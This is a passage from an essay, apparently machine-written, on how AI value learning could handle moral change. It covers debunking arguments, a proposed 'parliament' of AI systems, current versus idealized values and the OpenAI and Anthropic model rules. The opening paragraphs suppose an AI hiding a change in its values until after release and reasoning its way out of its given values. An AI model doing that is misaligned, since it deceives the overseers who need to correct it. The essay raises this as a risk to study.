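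A capable system might also reason about debunking arguments itself. Developers could try to keep the arguments from it, but it would probably find them online or work them out, and it might infer from the censorship that they are good. Training it to accept only sound debunking arguments is risky too. A system that learned to discount prejudice in favour of one's own species, because it comes from tribal instincts, might then discount loyalty to friends and family for the same reason. It could seek out arguments that would change its values in a direction it already favoured, or hide a change until after its release. It could also apply debunking arguments to its own values, since imperfect humans chose them.

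Dale and Saad conclude that it is safer for AI systems to change their values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much, provided that human overseers can correct them. A bad response could make a safe system dangerous, and a good one would not fix a system that was already dangerous. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes as long as none destroys her future. Their argument is persuasive for a system that starts with tolerable values, but less so for the machine of 1956, whose overseers would have shared most of its errors and had little reason to correct them.

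### A parliament of AI systems

To put this caution into practice, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only if a large share of its members vote to do so. Members cannot act on their own, and humans can replace them. Dale and Saad hope that different members will fall for different arguments, so that a bad argument leaves the parliament deadlocked instead of leading it to do something disastrous.

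As an illustration, Dale and Saad suggest training three copies of GPT-4, one to respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist (who believes that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and one as a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral truth. This parliament of three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. It would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing. Dale and Saad do not report running the test.

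The safety of the design depends heavily on how independent the members are. Suppose each of the three accepts one bad argument in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three will accept about one bad argument in a thousand. If half of each member's failures have a shared cause, such as the text they learned from, all three will accept about one in twenty, which is fifty times as many. Three copies of one model with different instructions would have a lot in common, including most of the assumptions of their period. A utilitarian and a deontologist from 1956, for example, might easily have agreed about things that both would now reject.

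The proposal also relies on inaction being fairly safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it isn't in combat or on a motorway, where doing nothing can be fatal. Inaction also fails in ordinary conversation. If the members of the parliament disagree about what to tell the user with a free week, silence would not help him, and he would get whichever answer the developers had chosen as the default.

A demand for broad agreement favours existing arrangements, including unjust ones. The British Parliament needed only a majority to abolish the slave trade, and still took about twenty years to do it. Some of its members owned plantations in the West Indies, and any one of them could have blocked abolition if the vote had to be unanimous.

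## Learning the values people hold now

The simplest instruction for a value-learning system is to find out what people value today and act on it. Following it requires no theory of moral progress and no judgment about where anyone's values came from. The instruction has considerable merit, although the machine of 1956 makes it look like a bad one.

### The case for current values

Developers can roughly check claims about what people value now. If a system predicts that a user with a free week will prefer an answer about resting to another answer, the user can prove the prediction wrong by picking the other one. Nobody can check what the user would want after years of ideal reflection this way, so a developer could easily mistake her own opinions for the results of that reflection.

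People also have a claim to be served on their own terms. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He thought a person's own way of arranging his life was best because it was his own, even if it was not the best in itself. A woman who keeps the Sabbath and wants help planning her week around it does not need an assistant to ask first whether she would still keep it after studying comparative religion.

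The hardest argument to answer is that nobody has the authority to replace other people's values. No one appointed the staff of AI companies to do so, and people who have tried it in the past have a poor record. William Temple wanted poor children to start work at four, in the hope that they would come to like it. Mill himself, who worked for the East India Company for most of his career, exempted peoples he called barbarians from his principle of liberty and thought it legitimate to rule them by despotism if it improved them.

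Historical contingency does little to weaken this argument, because the user's respect for hard work and the convictions of an engineer who wants to correct it may both be accidents of history.

The case for serving people's current values is strongest for decisions that mainly affect the person making them. A landlord in 1956 who wanted help keeping Black tenants out also had settled values, but helping him act on them would have wronged other people. Serving current values is also not neutral about the past. The mill owner of 1830 had no authority to shape his workers' values, and a system that serves those values preserves his influence. Adaptive preferences raise the same difficulty.

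### How steady people's answers are

A system can learn current values only if people give fairly steady evidence of them. To measure how steady moral choices are, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public in *Moral Change or Noise?* which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts: dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, years on the waiting list, the chance of rejection, and the hours a week the patient could work afterwards. Participants with a strong work ethic could use the last fact to favour the patient who could work more.

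Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a different order and the patients sometimes swapped between sides, so that people would not recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 who completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

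For each repeated case, Keswani and colleagues measured how often each person departed from their own more frequent answer. Someone who saw a case ten times and chose Patient A eight times would have departed from her usual answer 20 percent of the time. The average rate ranged from 6 to 20 percent, depending on the case. The rate cannot exceed 50 percent, so 20 percent is high.

People wavered most over the cases they found hardest, and those who weighed many of the facts wavered more than those who relied on one or two, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the wavering.

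Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict people's choices. They compared the 153 least consistent people with the 147 most consistent, based on both their answers to repeated cases and how they weighed the facts from one session to the next. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less consistent group. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together.

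Some of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer only 80 percent of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20 percent of the time, even if her values never change. Predictions for the least consistent group generally got worse with time after training, which is better evidence that something shifted. Steady random noise would not cause this decline, though growing boredom might.

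The more consistent participants changed too, relying increasingly on whichever fact they thought most important. They may have worked out what they really believed, or got tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and ask whether a system should follow the earlier answers, the later ones or neither. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

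Researchers can learn almost nothing from two weeks of answers about how values change over generations. A society's values can change without anybody changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different upbringings take their place. Suppose 60 percent of a country's adults think idleness is shameful, but only 30 percent of those now reaching adulthood do. If newcomers replace a fiftieth of the adults each year, half the adults will be new after 25 years, and the share who think idleness is shameful will have fallen to 45 percent. Yet every one of these people could have given steady answers in a two-week study. Individuals can also waver from day to day for decades while the average stays the same.

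### Values and surface features

Even when a user's choices are perfectly consistent, a system still has to infer the reasons for them. If he always picks checklists that suggest something useful to do, he may value diligence or he may just like checklists. The system can distinguish these explanations only if he faces a choice that separates them, such as one between a checklist that recommends a nap and a paragraph that suggests something useful to do.

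In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) turned this ambiguity into a test. They gave language models 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user choosing between two AI tools. Within each set, the chosen tool always combined the same value with the same surface feature. For instance, the user might always prefer a formal tool that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The model then had to predict which tool the user would choose when the features were swapped, so that the tool that avoided harm was informal and the one that promoted justice was formal.

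A model that always followed the value would score 1, a model that always followed the surface feature would score 0, and guessing would give about 0.5. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 0.30, and all of them did worse than guessing. Their scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving the models forty examples helped no more than giving them five, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. When Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to follow the underlying value, the average rose only to 0.33, and when they had the models reason step by step, it fell to 0.25.

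The scores also varied by value. Models followed a user's respect for tradition about half the time, more often than any other value. Self-improvement, perhaps the listed value closest to a work ethic, was among those they followed least.

In the examples, the value and the surface feature explained the user's choices equally well, so there was no evidence for favoring either. The scores therefore show which explanation the models tended to use, not how often they were wrong about a real person. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this perfect overlap a worst case, and accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable.

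The score of 0.33 is a clearer failure, because the instructions had removed the ambiguity. The same kind of model could match tools to values accurately when the researchers named the values, so the difficulty seems to be inferring which value a series of choices expresses.

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the much more capable models released since then may do better. Ashkinaze and colleagues also put the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them, so the test is only indirect evidence about systems that learn from large sets of human comparisons.

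The distinction matters for contingent values because surface features can become outdated faster than the values behind them. If a system in 1956 had learned that being polite meant calling people "sir" and "madam", it would have sounded stiff by 1976, even to users who cared about politeness as much as ever.

### A snapshot of a passing stage

A record of people's current values may be made at an unusual moment. Tzeng and Dignum describe a manager who tells an employee to withhold some information from a client until negotiations are over. The employee values honesty, and people who make such short-term compromises tend to return to their values later. A system that observed only the negotiations would infer that she cared little about openness.

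A system can also take its snapshot while a whole society's values are changing. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of growing concern for the environment, which a system with a fixed objective would not take into account.

Defenders of current values can reply that developers should simply measure those values again. Surveying a large group also removes much of the wavering that Keswani and colleagues found, because random changes in individuals' answers mostly cancel out. Suppose 730 of 1,000 raters recommend rest this year, and 690 of a new group of 1,000 do so in five years. If opinion had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear only about one time in twenty. A company could therefore detect a shift in its users' values without knowing whether any particular user had changed their mind.

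On this view, the machine of 1956 went wrong mainly because nobody updated it. If its owners had updated it every year, reformers would have persuaded people, and the machine would then have learned people's new values. Many people expect a civil service to work in much the same way, carrying out changes in public policy rather than leading them.

Later snapshots, however, are not independent of earlier ones. If people had consulted the machine about marriage and careers for five years, the answers its owners collected in 1961 would partly have reflected its advice. A new snapshot also doesn't show whether values have improved or declined, so a system that always followed current values would go along with a country that began persecuting people as readily as with one that stopped.

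### Whose values count

A model learns the current values of particular people, namely those who wrote its training text and those its developer hired to compare answers.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues measured one result of this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). They put ten questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. By default, all five models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the three newest models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to those of that country's people in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

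The questions covered topics such as religion, trust and national pride, but not work, so any conclusion about the work ethic is a guess. If the pattern extends to work, a user in Ethiopia, where people strongly agree that work is a duty, might get advice about her free week that suited someone in Canada, where agreement is much weaker. Newer models may be less skewed, but even a perfect national average could be wrong about her. A system that remembers a user's past conversations has less need to rely on its defaults.

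Using models from several companies would not remove a skew they all share. In the Deep Value Benchmark, pairs of models gave the same answer 74 percent of the time on average. If each model had independently followed the value 30 percent of the time, they would have agreed only 58 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Models from different developers agreed 72 percent of the time, almost as often as models from the same developer, which agreed 77 percent of the time.

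Combining many people's answers can also make predictions about individuals less accurate. In the kidney study, the model trained on everybody's answers predicted individuals less well than the models trained on one person each, for consistent and inconsistent people alike. The combined model was also a different kind of model, so combining the answers may not explain the whole gap.

Developers have started to ask the public directly. OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people for an earlier version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. It later had a model rank answers according to the Spec, and found that people's own views mostly agreed with the rankings. The company acknowledges that some of this agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences. A sample of 1,000 can also be too small to show differences between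 groups. If it consisted of 50 people from each of 20 countries, the margin of error for each country would be about 14 percentage points.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. Faithfulness is the foundation of the others, and the company describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

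These rules give a lot of weight to what people want now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Firm limits apply only where people need protection. A model can use past conversations to work out what someone wants. It may argue for one side if the user asks it to, but it should not do so just because the user would probably like to hear it.

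OpenAI gives considered values a smaller role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an instruction for GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made". The user can still prove the prediction wrong, which preserves the main advantage of relying on current values.

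In the same passage, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose", so people should work out for themselves how their values develop. The Spec also tells models to follow relevant social norms by default, which ties them more closely to their own period. In 1956, those norms included separate job advertisements for men and women.

Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude. It wants Claude to be a good and wise agent, including where people are uncertain or disagree about morality. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Fortune (2026) covered a new version of the constitution that January.

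Anthropic and OpenAI treat people's present wishes fairly similarly. Anthropic asks Claude to look for the goals behind a request and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It gives considered values more weight than OpenAI does, because it also asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being and to consider whether they would endorse their reliance on Claude if they thought it over. A user who asked for a work schedule every evening of his week off would get one under either company's rules, but Claude would have more reason to ask whether he was all right.

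Anthropic is also more explicit about moral change. rickmossart's *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* quotes its instruction that Claude should recognise that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving" and not adopt a fixed ethical framework. The company expects parts of the constitution to look misguided later. Claude is still supposed to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's hope that "many humans across ethical traditions" would find Claude sensible and open-minded. Claude can therefore question a common value in conversation, but should be slow to act against it.

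Both documents are better evidence of what the companies intend than of what their models do. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Newsroom America reports, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case, because people often regret sending one. A harder case would be a personnel manager in 1956 who wanted help wording an advertisement for male applicants only. He would have been calm, acting legally and following his office's norms, and more time to think would probably not have changed his mind. An assistant with either set of instructions might have objected if its makers had recognised the harm, but few of them would have recognised it in 1956.

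## Learning the values people would hold after ideal reflection

The personnel manager who wanted to advertise for men only might have changed his mind after working for twenty years beside women in the jobs he was filling. Idealized values are the values people would hold if their knowledge and reasoning improved in this way, usually by far more than anyone's could in a lifetime.

### The ideal adviser

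Philosophers developed the idea to explain what is good for a single person. Peter Railton's example is a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew everything about his body, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. For Railton, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no mistakes in reasoning.

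The adviser says what the actual person should do, which may differ from what the adviser would do in his place. The philosopher Michael Smith illustrated this with the example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player got that close, he would lose control, so the rational version would advise him to smile and leave.

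In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith used the idea of a rational adviser to explain what people have reason to do. In his account, fully rational people have no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and a coherent set of desires. Smith expected all such people to want the same things done in the same circumstances, and accepted that if they would not, there are no moral facts. Railton's account of a person's good does not need this agreement, because Lonnie's adviser can want different things for Lonnie than another person's adviser wants for that person.

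### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied a similar idea to everyone alive. He proposed a goal for a future superintelligent AI, which would predict what people would want under better conditions and act on the wishes they would share. He did not explain how to build an AI that could follow this goal.

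It would start from the minds of all the billions of people now living, and the programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's. It would then predict how four changes would affect those wishes:

- **Knowing more.** Fred, the essay's running character, asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would ask for box B if he knew.
- **Thinking faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
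- **Being more the people they wish they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. Since a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, the AI should not count it among the things Fred wants.
- **Having grown up further together.** People form their values by living and arguing with others, so the AI would have to predict those influences too.

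Some of these predictions would deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky calls a prediction "distant" if the person would find it hard to understand or accept today. A prediction has "spread" if the person could easily end up wanting any of several things, and "muddle" if the person's wishes contradict each other. For example, someone might refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not.

When combining the results, the AI would weigh how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people share it. A strong, clear wish shared by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one shared by 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify protecting the world's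 cheesecakes, but not urging people to fill their lives with them.

When people's predicted wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open and wait for them to decide. If the whole prediction is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

Two days after finishing the essay, Yudkowsky had revised the proposal. He had decided that the system's main job should be to find out what people would want to replace it with, and that his rules for weighing agreement were guesses that the replacement might drop.

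The machine of 1956 learned the values of a few scientists at Dartmouth. If someone had run Yudkowsky's procedure that year, it would have given Black sharecroppers in Mississippi the same weight as the scientists and looked for convictions that people would abandon if they knew more. Yudkowsky wanted this. He mentions segregated buses and asks which practices that seem normal now will horrify people later.

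### Whether reflection removes the effect of history

Ideal reflection removes the effect of history from values that depend on a factual mistake. If people think idleness is shameful only because they believe it causes disease, accurate medical information will change their minds regardless of how they grew up. But many values do not depend on factual beliefs, and people have little to assess them with except their other values, which also have a history.

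Suppose Ruth grew up in a family that was ashamed of idle relatives, and Daniel in one that looked forward to its holidays all year. Both now have jobs and a free week, and they hold the same three convictions. The numbers show how strongly each person holds each conviction on a scale of ten.

| Conviction | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| It would be wrong of me to do nothing this week | 9 | 6 |
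| My healthy retired neighbour does nothing all year, and there is nothing wrong with that | 5 | 5 |
| Having a job makes no difference to whether idleness is wrong | 8 | 8 |

The three cannot all be true. If the neighbour's idleness is fine and having a job makes no difference, a week of idleness is fine for Ruth and Daniel too.

Ruth and Daniel reflect by the same rules. Each learns the relevant facts and then, if any of their own convictions still conflict, gives up the weakest. Both had believed that a week off ruins the habit of work. When they learn that it doesn't, the first conviction weakens by two points, to 7 for Ruth and 4 for Daniel. Ruth's weakest conviction is now the one about her neighbour, so she gives that up and concludes that he ought to find something useful to do. Daniel's weakest is the first, so he gives that up and takes the week off.

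Ruth and Daniel agreed about everything in the table before they reflected. Reflection led them to disagree about the free week and the neighbour, although neither made a mistake. They disagreed because their upbringings had left them three points apart in how strongly they held one conviction.

If the mistaken belief had accounted for five points instead of two, the first conviction would have fallen to 4 for Ruth and 1 for Daniel. Both would then have given it up, and reflection would have removed the effect of their upbringings. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of a value rests on errors that information can correct, and nobody has measured this for the work ethic.

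Ruth could also study where her conviction came from and trust it less if employers had instilled it. But Daniel would have to do the same with his fondness for holidays, and they might discount their convictions equally and still disagree.

### Would most people converge?

Ruth and Daniel may not be typical. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may want the same things but expect different consequences, in which case better evidence would lead them to agree. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought, considers this and several other reasons for optimism. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Surveys have found that as countries industrialised and then moved beyond industry, their values shifted in a similar direction, away from tradition and towards self-expression.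 Advanced AI could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that ideal reflection would lead people to the same values. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people with different values can agree on it. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. But with enough technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would think this a terrible waste.

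Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious practice until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The shared trend in the surveys is weak evidence too. It may be a single historical development that would have gone differently if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Or modern economies may reward liberal values, and might stop once human labour has no economic value. People who grew up with those values will naturally think the trend is an improvement.

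Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres each are still close together, but if they walk 100 miles each they may end up very far apart. On this view, people agree as much as they do partly because they have hardly begun to reflect. The comparison illustrates divergence better than it supports the claim that divergence is likely, because it assumes that the walkers have no common destination. Two people with maps to the same town would meet there however far they had to walk.

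Whether reflection would lead people to the same values depends partly on whether moral realism is true. If it is, careful thinkers could converge on the moral truth, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that truth to strike most people as strange, and many might refuse to act on it. If values depend on people's attitudes, reflection leaves many choices open, such as how to weigh a simple theory against a strong intuition, or how far to move from one's original views. The numbers in the table are choices of this kind, and no fact about the world could show that Ruth's 9 should have been a 6.

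This is a good argument against exact convergence, which Moorhouse and MacAskill need to assess. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, and they think even small disagreements could lose most of it. An assistant that helps people write letters and plan holidays can work with much less agreement.

If people do not converge, they might still bargain. In one of Forethought's examples, a group with ordinary moral views gets the Milky Way, while a smaller group that wants as much total wellbeing as possible gets all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. Bargains like this work best when the groups do not mind what the others do. Ruth now thinks that her neighbour should stop wasting his time, and giving her a galaxy would not make him stop.

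### One adviser and many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable even for one person. To say which life would be best for someone, her adviser has to know what each possible life is like from the inside and compare them. One such life might be that of an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. An adviser who remembers living in New York cannot experience that life as the farmer does, because not knowing the alternatives is part of the farmer's experience.

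The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But a person who suddenly remembered thousands of lives would be in a very odd state, and it is hard to see why her judgment at that moment should decide which life was best.

The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995, arguing that people need particular traits to appreciate particular lives and that no single person can have all of those traits at once. She also doubted that the adviser would have any authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser changed by so much experience might care about quite different things, so the actual person could reasonably ask why she should listen to the adviser.

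Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives already include her ideals about what kind of person to be. An adviser who starts from those ideals is not simply a stranger. Yudkowsky's procedure similarly relies on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Starting from a person's ideals helps with modest changes, but those ideals may give little guidance about what she should become after a thousand lifetimes.

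Sobel's difficulty is also less serious for small decisions. Advising Ruth about her week doesn't require comparing every life she could lead. She has probably had both restful and busy weeks, and can remember them well enough to compare them. The difficulty returns when she is choosing between a life organised around work and one in which work hardly matters, because each life would change the person who has to compare them.

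A panel could replace the single adviser. Many copies of Ruth could each live one life, report back, argue, and vote. No copy would have to hold all the lives in mind, but somebody would have to choose the voting rules, and different rules could produce different winners.

### No neutral way to idealize

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that this problem affects every version of the theory. He considers the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. On this view, there is no independent truth for the idealized person to find, so nobody can judge a method of idealizing by whether it finds the right answer.

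He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its code. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the line had not changed. Humans have no such line, and their desires, habits and principles are mixed together. The method of idealizing is supposed to sort these out, so its way of distinguishing an improvement from brainwashing cannot assume that they are already sorted.

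Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments, but nearly every altruist who reads it becomes an egoist. Being fully informed seems to require reading it. An altruist may regard the book beforehand as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would consider it a revelation. The order of reading could also matter, if reading a different book first would have kept her an altruist.

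Ruth and Daniel each gave up their weakest conviction, but they could also have followed other rules. If they had trusted their judgments about particular cases over general principles, both would have given up the third conviction, about jobs making no difference, and they would still agree. Both rules sound reasonable, yet the choice between them decided whether their upbringings led them to disagree.

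People could choose the idealization method themselves, but they may be as torn about methods as about everything else. They could also choose badly, for example by picking a method that stopped them from ever learning anything unwelcome. Asking which method they would choose after idealization is circular, and it rules out very few methods, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

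Carlsmith offers two replies in defense of the theory. Most reasonable methods may lead to roughly the same result, or some vagueness may be tolerable, as it is with baldness, where nobody can say how many hairs make the difference but some people are plainly bald. Similarly, none of his plausible idealized selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake.

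The second reply succeeds for extreme cases. It suggests that idealized values can be a fairly reliable guide to what to avoid even when they cannot set precise goals, which supports Yudkowsky's decision to require less agreement for preventing things than for promoting them. But people probably don't need an idealized self to know that they shouldn't eat bricks. They want help with questions like the value of hard work, on which reasonable methods are much more likely to give different answers.

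In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests taking small steps, each approved by the people who took the previous one. A society might first remove the most urgent dangers, then decide in calmer conditions how to reflect further. He accepts that this becomes less useful once the obvious improvements are done, and that even the early steps involve value judgments. Carlsmith agrees that the approach is reasonable. He himself concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers whom they are free to ignore, because reflection both discovers and creates a person's values.

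### Who could check the answer

Even if everyone agreed on a method, nobody could be sure that an AI had carried it out correctly. Carlsmith imagines meeting "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and can explain only that the result is a little like happiness, or abstract jazz. When Carlsmith says he would prefer a field of happy puppies, galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. An AI's prediction of Carlsmith's idealized values might sound like this whether it was correct or badly wrong.

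Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he sees a risk that the judge would reject any moral progress, because it will probably shock the people who come before it. Americans in 1800 would have found much about the year 2000 appalling, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge appointed in 1956 might have answered no after seeing an ordinary American wedding of today.

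Judges who keep asking for another attempt can also reintroduce their own values by waiting for a result that matches what they already believe. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4.

Predictions about what someone would want after a little reflection are easier to test. If a system predicts that Ruth would change her mind about her free week after reading three articles on rest, someone can give her the articles and ask. A good record on such tests would justify some trust in predictions about slightly longer reflection, but little in predictions about what she would want after a million years, because the errors that matter over that span may not appear in a week.

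### Looking beneath history

If the values people reach through reflection still depend on their history, a system might do better to look for values that depend very little on history. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, proposes defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that people share because they evolved as a social species. These preferences include a liking for flowers, parks and mild temperatures, a sense of fairness, and a strong objection to everyone being killed. AI systems would learn about them from evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the mind, and would do much of the research needed to complete that field.

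Evolved preferences would give an AI only a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. It would place humanity's survival above its extinction, but it might not rank a week of rest against a week of home repairs. In that case, an assistant that always recommended rest and one that always recommended repairs would both comply with the ordering. Dearnaley accepts this incompleteness. Where societies with the same evolved nature have settled on different norms, such as how far to put the group before the individual, the definition does not rank those norms.

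One commenter objected that evolved values conflict with each other and include a drive for power and dominance that nobody should copy into a machine. Dearnaley replied that the AI should learn the values people share and apply them to human interests, not its own. The commenter also pointed out that people evolved to favour their own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley answered that in a trading world of eight billion people, some with nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. This may be true, but it relies on reasoning about modern conditions and not on what evolved, so Dearnaley is using reflection to correct the evolved values.

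Dearnaley's proposal still uses reflection to deal with evolved tastes that now do harm. People evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and can now eat enough of them to kill themselves. Dearnaley suggests that AI systems should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. The wording is Yudkowsky's, to which Dearnaley adds "and also were more evolved". Another commenter concluded that the proposal continues Yudkowsky's more than it replaces it, and Dearnaley conceded that calling it an alternative had been an oversimplification.

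Evolutionary psychology is also an immature science. Dearnaley admits that much of it consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test. Evolved preferences are contingent too, though on much older history.

The shared core would probably include the least contingent parts of the work ethic, such as resentment of freeloaders and respect for skill. It would not determine whether a retired man who has already done his share may sit in his garden all year, so a system asked to settle the matter between Ruth and Daniel would need another basis for its answer.

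## Which changes in values an AI should leave room for

A system could also leave the question of idleness to Ruth and Daniel. Under the third target, it would help each of them with the week they have planned, without aiming at any particular view of idleness, and protect their chances of coming to a different view later. Such a system in 1956 might have started with its makers' opinions about marriage, but it would still have told users about the arguments against them and changed its advice as users changed their minds.

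An AI has to distinguish legitimate changes in values from other changes. A change is legitimate if the way it came about gives people reason to respect the new values. A woman who stops caring about hard work after a year of nursing a dying friend seems to have learned something. If she had gradually stopped caring about it through watching thousands of short videos on her phone, most people would be less inclined to respect her new values.

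### Ammann's argument

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann bases her case for taking this distinction seriously on three premises: human values can change, only some changes are legitimate, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. If all three are true, developers can go wrong either by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones.

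Ammann (2023) supports the first premise in *Premise one* by distinguishing three kinds of change in values. Replacement swaps one value for another on the same subject, as when a meat-eater comes to believe that animals matter morally and gives up meat. Development adds a value without removing any, as when a person who has always prized courage comes to prize compassion too. Refinement keeps a value but makes the person's understanding of it more detailed, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. A value-learning system could easily miss a refinement, because this person would say in a survey that honesty mattered to her both before and after the change.

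Ammann mainly argues that people keep meeting situations they have never considered, and sometimes have to change their values to form any view of those situations. Modern contraception, for example, changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women.

A critic could reply that people's deepest values stay fixed and only the means change. If I want a yellow box because I think it contains chocolates, I will lose interest when I find it empty, but I will still like chocolate. Perhaps a man who learns to love poetry has likewise found a new source of the pleasure he always wanted. Ammann answers that anyone can explain away any change by inventing a deeper value, but that doing so helps us predict very little. We can know that a man seeks pleasure without knowing whether he will come to like jazz. The dispute also matters less for AI than it may seem, because an assistant that considered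 only Ruth's deepest values would soon give her bad advice, even if those values never changed.

The second premise concerns how a change happens, not whether its result is good. Ammann describes a man who suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends several weeks listening to it, and comes to love it. A woman also comes to love it, but after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members jazz lovers. Most people would object only to how her taste changed, though both end up with the same harmless taste. Ammann suggests that the difference is how much each of them directed the change and could have stopped it. A third person, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a video site kept recommending it, falls somewhere in between.

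Some direct evidence supports the third premise. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that lasted for 14 days.

### Five tests of legitimacy

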